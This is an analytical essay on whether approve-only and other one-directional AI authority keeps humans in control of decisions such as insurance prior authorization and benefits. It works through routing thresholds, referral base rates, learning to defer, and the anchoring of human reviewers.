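# Does restricting AI to one-directional authority keep humans in control?

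## What one-directional authority is, and what staying in control would mean

In the United States, a doctor often needs an insurer's permission before giving a patient an expensive treatment. In this step, called prior authorization, the insurer checks whether the patient's health plan covers the care (*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, a guide from the health policy research group KFF). In February 2026 Optum, a health services company owned by UnitedHealth Group, introduced software that does much of this checking for insurers. The software converts the doctor's records into a computer-searchable form and compares them with clinical criteria. Insurers can choose from a range of settings, up to "fully automated approvals", but the software "does not auto-deny cases" (Optum, 2026). The trade reporter Pennic (2026) points out in *Optum Launches AI Platform to Erase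 Prior Auth Friction* that a person must therefore still handle any rejection.

This arrangement is an example of one-directional authority, a rule that lets an AI take one kind of action alone and leaves the opposite kind to humans. Here, approving is the permitted action, which the AI may take alone, and refusing is the reserved action, which only a human may take. When the AI does not take the permitted action, it passes the case to a person, which is called a referral. A request that the AI approves alone is called a cleared case, and no human looks at it.

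The rule keeps a person's name on every refusal. Whether it keeps people in control of who gets treated depends on things the rule does not mention, such as how a clinician judges a file that the software has already passed over, and how many such files arrive in a day.

Rules that let some decision-makers approve requests but not deny them are older than AI. In bill text from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, a health plan's ordinary staff may approve a request, but only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny or change one. Software now does some of this staff work, and legislators have begun to limit it in a similar way. Four states passed bills against AI denials in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139*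 (2026) permits AI to help with expedited approvals but requires a clinician to approve any denial based on medical necessity.

### How it differs from full automation and from advice

Under full automation, software takes both kinds of decision and no person has to look at either. At the other end of the range, the AI only recommends. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who reads an AI system's assessment of a customer's credit and then decides whether to lend. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run computing jobs, divides the same range into three settings. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. In the middle setting, which is the default, the agent works freely on the user's own project files but must get confirmation before it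 submits a job or changes anything outside those files. At "autopilot", the agent acts without asking.

One-directional authority belongs in that middle ground, but it is narrower than partial automation. An insurer could let software decide all the easy requests, both approvals and refusals, and send only the hard ones to people. That would be partial automation but not one-directional authority, which would send even the most obvious refusal to a person.

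The bank employee sees every customer and gets advice on all of them, while a clinician behind approve-only software sees only the requests the software did not approve. The arrival of a file is therefore itself a kind of advice, because the software would already have approved a request that clearly met the criteria.

### Three forms

The design comes in three forms:

- Approve only: Scotland's benefits agency lets a computer award a child payment but not turn one down.
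- Clear only: software may pass a scan as normal or a bag as harmless, but only a radiologist may diagnose cancer and only an officer may seize the bag.
- Recoverable actions only: a software agent may isolate a suspicious email but not wipe a disk, and a car's emergency brake may stop the car but leaves the driver to decide where it goes next.

The Scottish case shows that one-directional authority can run on a fixed list of rules, without a learned model. According to mygov.scot's public guide *Automated decision making*, the agency automates a decision only where the outcome favours the applicant. For the Scottish Child Payment, a computer checks the application against the award criteria and makes the award if they are met. Otherwise, a case worker assesses the application by hand. But an unmet condition does not always lead to a referral. Two of the Best Start Grants go automatically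 to families who already receive the child payment and meet the other criteria. A family without that payment gets no automatic grant, and no case worker assesses it for one until it applies.

Designers of software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other programs, sort actions by whether they can be undone. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that, when running on its own, can isolate an email or cut off a live session but needs explicit human authorization to wipe data or destroy a credential. It must also supply a script to reverse each action it proposes. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers label each action in advance as never, maybe or always irreversible. The system scrolls a page automatically but waits for the user before uploading a file. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user, so an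 AI helps decide what the system may do alone.

"Recoverable" is a demanding standard. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is responsible must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A private edit to a file can meet these conditions if a saved copy exists, but a message to a customer cannot, even if the sender deletes it a minute later. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the designer chooses whether a human must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself, so putting an action on the permitted list does not make it reversible.

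### The argument for the design

An insurer that wrongly approves a treatment pays for care that the plan did not owe, whereas a wrong refusal may leave a patient without treatment. Undark (2026) cites a Commonwealth Fund survey in which 41% of people who had been denied prior authorization said that the denial delayed their care, and more than a quarter said that their health problem got worse as a result. These are patients' own reports, and they cover justified denials as well as mistaken ones, but they give some idea of how a refusal can affect patients.

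Appeals repair only part of the damage. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, cite a study of Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of public insurance for older Americans, in which nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. Yet patients appeal only a small fraction of denials. (Those who do appeal probably have the stronger cases, so the figure does not mean that four refusals in five are wrong.)

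Software that can approve but not refuse can, on its own, make only the less harmful mistake, a wrong approval. If a wrong refusal does twenty times the harm of a wrong approval, and the software would make ten mistakes of each kind, full automation would cause 210 units of harm. Approve-only authority would cause 10 if the clinicians who take over the refusals correct all ten mistakes, and 110 if they repeat half of them. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what the clinicians do.

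The argument for software agents is similar. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an error a chatbot could correct becomes a lasting change once an agent has tools to act with, and that later steps build on it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore treats reversibility as the most important criterion for how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost".

The argument fits clear-only systems less well. When software passes a scan as normal without a radiologist, its worst possible error is a missed cancer, which is usually more harmful than an unnecessary second look. The case for clearing scans automatically has to depend on how rarely the software misses something and on what radiologists do with the time they save.

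Another advantage of the design is that people with good claims get their answer sooner. AHIP (2025), the American health insurers' trade association, describes a pledge by participating plans to give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time in 2027, where the paperwork is complete. Medical professionals are to keep reviewing every request that a plan does not approve for clinical reasons. Automation is still spreading. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*, reported in December that the insurer Humana and a Louisiana health system were trying out AI that largely automates the requests.

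Automating approvals could also save reviewers time. Mello and colleagues note that insurers approve most requests, so the clear ones are good candidates for automation, which would free medical staff for the complex ones. UnitedHealthcare, the largest American health insurer, told CBS News that it approves about 92% of requests within 24 hours. If software could handle most of those, reviewers would have only a small fraction of the requests left. Edmund Lai, a computer scientist in New Zealand, made the same case to the broadcaster RNZ (2025) about software that renews welfare benefits when they expire. The software handles routine renewals, and a human looks at the others.

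Insurers appear to agree. In a survey of 93 insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state regulators, 68% said they used or were exploring AI for prior authorization approvals, while only 9 insurers said the same of denials (Healthcare Brew, 2025). The answers were self-reported, and the subject had already brought insurers bad publicity.

### Formal control and effective control

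A human with the legal or technical power to make a decision has formal control over it. Effective control also requires that the human's own judgement of the case determine the outcome and be able to correct the AI's errors.

Humans can have sole authority to refuse claims without having any real control over the refusals. A resolution that medical societies brought to the American Medical Association in 2023 cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into the insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in a process that used AI, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Doctors made all of these refusals, so a rule reserving refusals to doctors would have changed nothing.

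The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example from public administration. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when an override was appropriate. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides.

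Claims about who has the final say therefore prove less than they seem to. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, US Senator Blumenthal (2025) recalled a Senate subcommittee's findings from the documents of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Denial rates for admission to certain facilities that treat patients after a hospital stay had risen while UnitedHealthcare and other insurers were investing heavily in predictive technology. The insurers said the technology did not have final authority over the denials. The timing does not show that the tools were responsible, since denials and investment could rise together for many reasons. But the insurers' answer does not rule this out, because it concerns only formal control.

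Four questions help to tell the two kinds of control apart in a given system.

Under approve-only authority, the written rule requires a human to decide every refusal but lets the software approve cases alone, so even formal human control over individual cases is incomplete.

One test of whether a reviewer controls a decision is whether the outcome would change if the reviewer's view did. If two clinicians would disagree about a file when reading it fresh, but both refuse it when it arrives as a referral, the referral has determined the outcome. In the Polish offices where managers prohibited overrides, an adviser's opinion could not change the outcome.

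Human control also depends on whether the reviewer catches the AI's errors, which means identifying which referred requests should have been approved. Independence alone doesn't ensure this, since a reviewer who tossed a coin would be independent of the software. No one reviews the cases the AI clears, so a wrong approval may never come to light unless someone later checks a sample.

One test of control is whether anyone can see and change the routing rule. Many AI systems give each case a score, and the routing threshold is the score at which the AI stops acting alone and refers the case to a person. Whoever sets the threshold determines how many cases people see, and which ones. A clinician may have full power over the cases they receive without having any say in which cases those are. The usual lists of safeguards leave this gap. The four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS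 paper takes from earlier research mostly concern the reviewer, who needs a means of overriding the system, enough information to judge its output, the freedom to act on that judgement and intentions that suit the role. A reviewer could meet all four and still not know that the threshold is badly set.

### Terms for what goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. The EDPS paper describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with an AI suggesting a classification for each. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. A reader may also skip a corner of a scan because the software marked nothing there. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which users disregard a system's useful contributions because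 they distrust AI in general.

Anchoring is the pull of a first value or verdict on a later judgement. A house buyer who has seen an asking price of $500,000 tends to value the house nearer to that figure than a buyer who has seen none. The first verdict can come from a person or a machine. Mello and colleagues report a concern that AI-written case summaries give medical reviewers an idea of the right answer before they have weighed the evidence.

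Alert fatigue means paying less attention to warnings because most of them turn out not to matter. A nurse who has heard false alarms all night is slower to respond to the next one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar problem, "approval fatigue," in which users of software agents get so many requests for permission that they click "approve" by reflex.

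The base rate is the share of cases in a group that have a given feature. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of the other cases that it correctly clears. Suppose that 10,000 people come for cancer screening and 60 of them have cancer, a base rate of 0.6%. Software with 90% sensitivity refers 54 of the 60 to a radiologist and clears the other 6. If its specificity is also 90%, it clears 8,946 of the 9,940 healthy people and refers 994. The radiologist receives 1,048 scans, about one in twenty of which shows cancer.

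Now suppose an insurer uses software of the same quality on 1,000 requests, 80 of which deserve refusal. That 8% is the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare does not approve within a day, and it is surely too high, since some of those will be good requests that take longer. The software refers 72 of the 80 to a clinician, along with 92 of the 920 good requests, so 44% of the requests the clinician reviews deserve refusal. The first program is just as accurate, but a person it refers is very probably healthy.

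## How the AI divides cases between itself and the reviewers

The accuracy figures in these examples depend on both the software and the routing threshold. With a stricter threshold, the same program would refer more of the requests that deserve refusal to the reviewers, and more of the good ones too.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a threshold to look for fraud. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes software that uses data from each claim as it arrives to calculate the probability that the request is fraudulent. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the software flags the request if this score is above a threshold, and a member of staff reviews it and approves or declines the advance.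 The department can approve the rest automatically, unless another fraud control flags them.

DWP writes in the record that a human makes all payment decisions. Yet it compares waiting times with those for requests that are "approved automatically", so it apparently does not count automatic approvals as decisions.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) describes software from the company Anterior that recommends either approval or escalation to a person, never denial, and gives no probability with its answer. An insurer that uses it can't adjust the threshold for approval, although the software must still apply one.

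### Coverage and errors

Coverage is the share of cases that the AI clears alone. The error rate among cleared cases is the share that it should not have cleared. Both measures come from selective prediction, the study of software that may decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off, in which software that answers fewer cases can make fewer mistakes on those it answers. The designer looks for the threshold at which the AI clears as many cases as possible while the error rate stays under a limit.

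Ordinary selective prediction can use two thresholds. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a version in which the software answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and passes everything in between to a person. One-directional authority keeps only one of these thresholds, so clinicians receive the doubtful requests mixed with those the software would confidently have refused.

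Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 do not meet its rules. The AI approves 7,000, 70 of them wrongly, so its coverage is 70% and the error rate among cleared cases is 1%. It refers the other 3,000 to clinicians, including the remaining 930 that fail the rules. The base rate of failing requests is 10% overall but 31% among those that reach a clinician, because the AI has already approved 6,930 requests that meet the rules.

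The table compares this setting with a tighter and a looser threshold, using invented figures for the same software.

| | Tighter | Middle | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the AI approves | 5,000 | 7,000 | 8,500 |
| Wrong approvals | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Error rate among cleared cases | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Requests referred to clinicians | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Referred requests that fail the rules | 980 | 930 | 800 |
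| Base rate among referred requests | 20% | 31% | 53% |

Moving from the middle setting to the looser one halves the clinicians' work but nearly triples the wrong approvals. Most of the requests left for the clinicians to review then fail.

The 31% failure rate averages two very different groups. The AI would refer 1,500 of the 3,000 requests even at the looser threshold, and 53% of those fail. Among the other 1,500, which only just missed approval, fewer than 9% fail. A clinician who does not see the scores cannot tell from the referral alone which group a request belongs to.

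Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in real screening data. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, they scored 114,229 past mammograms with Mirai, an open-source program that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year. Doctors had confirmed cancer within 12 months of 864 of these scans (0.76%). With a threshold of 0.05, the program would have cleared 36% of the scans, including 49 with cancer, and the cancer rate among the rest would have been 1.1%. With a threshold of 0.20, it would have cleared 75%, including 223 with cancer, and the rate among the rest would have been 2.2%. Radiologists had missed 82 of those 223 cancers, so the looser threshold would have missed 141 that they caught.

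DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of its software, reports a similar concentration. Staff confirmed fraud in flagged requests 2.9 times as often as in a random sample. "Fraud" here means that a member of staff declined the advance.

### The cost rule

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the theory of where to put a threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow. The method is to assign a penalty to each mistake and each refusal to answer, then choose the rule with the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty for handing over a case is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the software should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and otherwise hand over the case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the software doesn't need the exact probability,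 only whether it is above or below each threshold.

For approve-only software the rule is simpler. Let p be the probability that a request fails the insurer's rules. Approving the request costs, on average, p times the cost of a wrong approval, and referring it costs one review. The AI should therefore approve when

p < cost of a review ÷ cost of a wrong approval.

If a review costs $50 and a wrong approval costs $1,000, the AI should approve requests with less than a 5% chance of failing.

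The rule applies to each request, so the average error rate is a poor guide to whether a threshold is right. At the looser setting in the table, only 2.4% of the AI's approvals are wrong, well below 5%, even though 130 of the 1,500 extra requests it approves there fail, or 8.7%. Approving one of these extra requests saves $50 in review but costs about $87 on average in wrong approvals. Reviews and wrong approvals together cost $270,000 at the tighter setting, $220,000 at the middle one and $275,000 at the looser one.

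This calculation assumes that clinicians never make mistakes. Suppose instead that they approve 10% of the failing requests they see and refuse 2% of the good ones, and that each wrong refusal does $5,000 of harm. The threshold then rises from 5% to 15%. At 15%, approving a request costs $150 on average. Referring it also costs $150: $50 for the review, $15 for the chance that the clinician approves a failing request, and $85 for the chance that the clinician refuses a good one.

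With these figures, the looser setting becomes the cheapest of the three, at $425,000 compared with $520,000 for the middle one. Clinicians would wrongly refuse about 41 requests at the middle setting and 14 at the looser one. So although the AI never refuses anyone, its threshold affects how many requests clinicians wrongly refuse.

The mammogram study's result also depends on the reviewers. Bernstein and colleagues chose the 0.05 threshold because it would not increase missed cancers overall, provided that radiologists with fewer scans to read caught 30% of the remaining cancers they would otherwise have missed. They stress that the 30% is hypothetical. If the true figure were 10%, about 17 more cancers would be missed, based on their numbers. If it were 70%, the program could clear 53% of scans without increasing missed cancers overall.

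### Learning to defer

A clinician may judge requests for back surgery well and requests for rare drugs badly. A method called learning to defer trains software to account for such differences when it decides whether to hand over a case.

Madras and colleagues introduced the method. Earlier researchers had trained software with a fixed penalty for each case it passed to a human. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the human's expected error on the case, and trained the software to reduce the errors of the whole system. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the human's expected error is the same on every case, as when the human is always right. Otherwise the approaches can differ. For example, if the software is bad at spotting an unusual form of melanoma but the doctor is worse, the software should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

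They tested the idea with simulated decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain. One was accurate but ignored fairness, another was strongly biased, and a third was unreliable for some groups. In each scenario, learning to defer made decisions more accurate, fairer or both. It is harder to say how well this carries over to real offices, where people's mistakes may be less regular.

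An approve-only rule also limits how the software can protect a group from a biased reviewer. Software with full authority could decide more of the group's cases itself, approving some and denying others. Approve-only software can protect the group only by approving more of its members' requests.

Later work improved the mathematics. Developers can't easily minimise the total number of mistakes the software and the expert make between them, so they train the software on a substitute measure. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) provides a measure that leads to the best division of cases given enough data, and that requires only samples of the expert's past decisions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops guarantees for systems that choose among several experts.

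According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most research on learning to defer still works offline, using stored cases and past expert decisions. A deferral rule learned this way can go out of date when the cases or the reviewers change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses changes in the reviewers. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study software that learns, while in use, which of a language model's answers are reliable.

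### What the threshold decides

The person who sets the threshold can change which cases clinicians see without deciding any referred case. The insurer in the example can move from the middle setting to the looser one without any clinician's agreement, and clinicians then no longer see 1,500 requests, 130 of which fail the rules.

An approve-only rule does not limit this power. If the threshold is loose enough, the AI approves every request, and the clinicians, who alone can refuse requests, never see any. If it is strict enough, the clinicians review every request, as they did before the software was introduced.

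Standard statistical criteria don't remove the choice either. Bernstein and colleagues obtained their 0.20 threshold by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and they call the result mathematically optimal. But healthy scans outnumbered cancers by 131 to 1 in their data, so maximising that sum means treating one missed cancer as no worse than 131 unnecessary readings. A hospital might accept that trade-off, but it should do so knowingly. The researchers recommend no threshold, and write that choosing one would require policy decisions about matters such as risk tolerance, staffing and patients' preferences.

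Outsiders may find it hard to check what threshold an organisation has chosen. DWP's public record doesn't give one, and the department uses an exemption in freedom of information law to withhold the software's design and how widely it is used. It has a plausible reason, since fraudsters could use such details to stay below the threshold. But claimants therefore cannot tell how much of the checking is still done by people.

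### Drift and staffing

A threshold's effect can also change while its number stays the same. Suppose the share of failing requests in the example doubles to 2,000 in 10,000, but the software's sensitivity and specificity don't change. The AI now approves 6,300 requests, 140 of them wrongly, so the error rate among cleared cases rises from 1% to 2.2%. The clinicians receive 3,700 requests instead of 3,000, and half of them fail.

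The scores can also go wrong. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the requests scored at 5% actually fail. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that calibration can deteriorate even while a program's overall accuracy remains stable, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy could miss the change. According to *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), moderate changes in the data mainly distort the probabilities and call for recalibration, while severe changes can spoil the ranking of cases and call for retraining. Moving the threshold can compensate for scores that are all too low, but it can't help much if bad requests no longer score higher than good ones.

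Some methods of setting thresholds come with a mathematical guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes conformal risk control, which uses past cases with known outcomes to choose a setting that keeps the expected error below a limit. The guarantee holds only if new cases are statistically interchangeable with the past ones, and drift breaks that condition. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends testing for drift and setting thresholds on a large sample, with a margin for statistical error.

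Saketos and colleagues point out that when their system accepts the language model's answer, nobody finds out whether it was correct. If the system overestimates the reliability of some type of answer, it accepts more answers of that type and so loses the evidence that would correct the overestimate. Their algorithm therefore uses the lowest reliability that is plausible given the evidence, so it refers more cases to reviewers at first. An organisation can also have people check a random sample of cleared cases.

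Staffing often affects the threshold as well. If the insurer's clinicians can review only 1,500 requests, the insurer can loosen the threshold until the AI refers no more than that. Wrong approvals then rise from 70 to 200, although nobody has decided that the additional 130 are acceptable.

Some designs fix in advance the share of cases that reviewers see. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, tested a rule that treats the 70% of scans with the lowest AI scores as negative. These scans included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 625 of the 1,812 diagnosed between screenings. A fixed share makes staffing predictable, but if cancer becomes more common, the software still clears the same share of scans and misses more cancers.

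Capacity also varies from day to day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes that a team's work can be balanced over a month without being balanced each day. A department with enough reviewers on average may still have a backlog every Monday. Saketos and colleagues worked out the best policy for this situation, assuming that the experts are always right. Because referring a case delays later ones, the threshold for referral depends on the length of the queue. When the queue is full, the system has to use the AI's answer.

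Under that policy, an insurer's AI might approve a request on a busy day and refer an identical one on a quiet day. The insurer could instead keep the threshold fixed and let the queue grow, but a patient who waits long enough for a decision is in much the same position as one whose request a clinician has refused.

### Who gets referred

A single threshold can send some groups to review much more often than others. In the year to March 2025, DWP's software was 2.27 times as likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals as those from UK nationals. Staff declined about the same proportion of the referred requests in both groups. Non-UK nationals were therefore more than twice as likely to have a request held up for review and then approved. The typical delay was one day, which is short but can matter to people asking for help with their bills.

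IMA (2026) reports that a British watchdog for citizens' rights visited the department and was assured that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. Software that leaves out nationality can still refer one nationality more often if the claim details it uses differ between nationalities.

The age figures are clearer evidence of a fault. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but staff were only 0.58 times as likely to decline their requests once referred. DWP concluded that the software was working less well than expected for some age groups and said it would retrain it. Even this test depends on the reviewers' judgment, because if staff tended to decline whatever the software referred, wrong referrals would look correct too.

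Selvaraj and colleagues compared the software's error rates by sex and race on 7,166 prior authorization requests that nurses had also reviewed. The software disagreed with the nurses on 5.8% of women's requests and 6.3% of men's, well within the researchers' preset tolerance of five percentage points. The data were too sparse to settle the question for race. But the error rate combines wrong approvals with unnecessary escalations. A wrong approval gets a patient treated, while an unnecessary escalation makes the patient wait, so two groups with the same error rate could fare quite differently.

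Unequal referral can arise even when the designers intend no harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that software tends to be less certain about groups under-represented in its data, and uncertainty triggers a referral. Average results can hide the problem. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting software skip uncertain cases generally improves its average accuracy but can widen the gaps between groups.

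One possible response is to give each group its own threshold. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined software that predicts pupils' answers and abstains on about 20% of cases overall. The software abstained on 15–18% of cases in the younger year groups and 22–29% in the older ones, and equal rates would have required separate thresholds. If an insurer or a benefits office used separate thresholds, two applicants from different groups could have the same score, yet one would be approved immediately and the other sent for review.

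## How a referral changes the reviewer's judgement

A clinician can infer from a referral that the request is more likely than average to fail the insurer's rules, even if the screen shows no score, reason or recommendation.

In the example of 10,000 requests, the AI at the middle threshold refers 930 of the 1,000 failing requests (93%) and 2,070 of the 9,000 valid ones (23%). A failing request is therefore about four times as likely as a valid one to reach a clinician. There is one failing request for every nine valid ones among all requests, but about four for every nine among those referred.

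A referral is stronger evidence of a failing request when the threshold is looser. A failing request is about twice as likely as a valid one to reach a clinician at the tighter setting, and about ten times as likely at the looser one. If the insurer loosens the threshold over a weekend, Monday's referrals look the same as Friday's, but each is a much stronger sign that something is wrong. A clinician who doesn't know the threshold can't tell how much weight to give a referral.

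Software may also refer a request because a scanned page is illegible or because it has no criteria for the treatment. Such a referral is little indication of whether the request is valid, but if the screen doesn't show the reason, the clinician may treat the referral like any other.

### Justified updating and bias

A clinician is justified in taking the referral into account. When they can't decide about a borderline file, they will be right more often, on average, if they remember that about a third of referred requests fail.

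A patient could still object if a clinician refuses a borderline request partly because other people's referred requests tend to fail, since the patient would lose a treatment for a reason that isn't in their medical record. An insurer that wants as few mistakes as possible would want its clinicians to use that base rate, while a patient who was promised an individual decision might not, and statistics can't show which of them is right.

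A referral biases the reviewer when it moves their decision further than the evidence warrants. This can happen through double counting. After months of reviewing referrals, a clinician has learned that about a third of them fail. That figure already reflects the software's sorting, because the queue contains only requests the software did not approve. If the clinician then hesitates over a file and treats the lack of approval as a further reason for doubt, they are using the same fact twice.

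A referral can also anchor the clinician's judgement. The clinician starts from a presumption of refusal and adjusts too little while reading the file, or searches it for the fault they assume the software found.

A referral should move a reviewer further towards refusal when the software is accurate than when it isn't. A reviewer who moves just as far when the referrals are random is biased. Experimenters can therefore detect bias by attaching wrong or random labels to cases and seeing whether people still follow them.

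### Separating skill from strictness

A clinician who starts refusing more valid requests may have become worse at telling valid requests from invalid ones, or may simply have become stricter. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two explanations.

The theory assumes that the reviewer forms an overall impression of each request, which can be placed on a scale where higher values mean the request looks more likely to fail. Failing requests have higher values on average than valid ones, but the two groups overlap because some valid requests are badly documented and some failing ones look convincing. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures how well the reviewer tells the groups apart. Researchers write this distance as d′ and often call it sensitivity, but "discrimination" avoids confusion with the share of positive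 cases that a test catches. The reviewer refuses requests above a point on the scale called the decision criterion.

Moving the criterion reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A stricter clinician refuses more failing requests and also more valid ones. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, the clinician has to get better at telling valid requests from failing ones.

Now suppose that a clinician reviews the 3,000 referred requests with a d′ of 2, considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, and has evidence that is independent of the AI's. Valid requests average 0 on the scale and failing ones average 2, and each group forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The clinician makes the fewest mistakes by refusing every request that is more likely to fail than to be valid, which puts the criterion at

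d′ ÷ 2 + ln(valid requests ÷ failing requests) ÷ d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal numbers of valid and failing requests, the criterion would be 1, halfway between the averages. With 2,070 valid and 930 failing requests, it is 1.4. About 8.1% of valid requests lie above that point, so the clinician wrongly refuses 167 of them. The clinician also approves 255 failing requests that lie below it.

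A clinician who counts the referral twice multiplies the odds of failure by four a second time. This lowers the criterion by 0.7, to 0.7. About 24.2% of valid requests lie above the new criterion, so the clinician wrongly refuses about 501 of them, although the AI has refused none.

The table adds a clinician who ignores the referral and assumes that 10% of the requests fail, as in the whole pool.

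| Use of the referral | Criterion | Valid requests refused | Failing requests approved | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 2.1 | 37 | 502 | 539 |
| Counts it once | 1.4 | 167 | 255 | 422 |
| Counts it twice | 0.7 | 501 | 90 | 591 |

All three clinicians are equally good at telling valid requests from failing ones. Counting the referral once gives the fewest mistakes, and counting it twice gives more than ignoring it. But even counting it once, which is justified, raises wrong refusals from 37, the figure when it is ignored, to 167. An insurer could describe all 167 as purely human decisions, but the clinician would have approved 130 of those requests had they not known that the software had referred them.

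### How the assumptions limit the example

These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't predict what would happen at a real insurer. The clinician here is worse at telling valid requests from invalid ones than the clinician in the earlier cost calculation, who refused only 2% of valid requests. A clinician who is better at this has fewer borderline files, so the criterion matters less.

These totals also depend on weighting both mistakes equally. If a wrong refusal does five times the harm of a wrong approval, as in the cost calculation, the best criterion rises to 2.2 and the clinician wrongly refuses only about 28 valid requests. Double counting raises that to about 137. Both numbers are much lower than under equal weighting, but double counting still multiplies wrong refusals by almost five.

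Independence is the least realistic assumption. The clinician and the software usually read the same records. If a vague note from the doctor led the software to refer a valid request, the same note will probably make the request look weak to the clinician. The valid requests in the queue then look weaker than valid requests in general, so a clinician applying the same criterion refuses a larger share of them, even without counting any evidence twice.

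The calculation also treats all 3,000 referrals alike, although the half that only just missed approval are far less likely to fail than the rest. A clinician who knew which group each request belonged to, and used the best criterion for each group, would make about 332 mistakes in total instead of 422. More information from the AI would therefore help a clinician who weighed it correctly. Several experiments have tested how well people weigh such information.

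### Experiments with an explicit verdict

In most of these experiments, participants see the AI's answer, which is more than a clinician learns from a bare referral. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) recruited 376 volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. The others rated 12 pairs on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. One group saw no labels. The rest saw a label on each pair and were told that it came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

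The labels still changed the answers. With the "same" label, volunteers accepted 72% of the true matches and 25% of the false ones. With the "different" label, they accepted 66% and 17%. Both rates fall when people become stricter. The criterion for calling two faces the same was 0.05 with the "same" label and 0.27 with the "different" label, while the volunteers' ability to tell true matches from false ones showed no clear change. Around the middle of the rating scale, the shift was a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain", but the average rating moved by only 0.39 of a point.

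Volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%), but labels from the two sources affected them about equally. So asking reviewers whether they trust the software may reveal little about how much it influences them.

The shift of 0.22 between the two labels is about a third of the 0.7 in the insurance example. If a clinician's criterion fell by 0.22 from its best value, the clinician would wrongly refuse about 246 valid requests instead of 167. The figure of 501 therefore represents a much stronger bias than Howard and colleagues measured. The volunteers also didn't know the labels were worthless, so it was reasonable to give the labels some weight.

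An earlier study, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), used labels that were mostly right and found that accuracy fell on the pairs with wrong ones. Howard and colleagues found little sign that labels made people worse at telling the pairs apart. This is evidence against one explanation of the earlier result, that labels draw attention away from the faces, because distracted people should do worse. The volunteers seem to have examined the faces as well as before but required a different amount of evidence.

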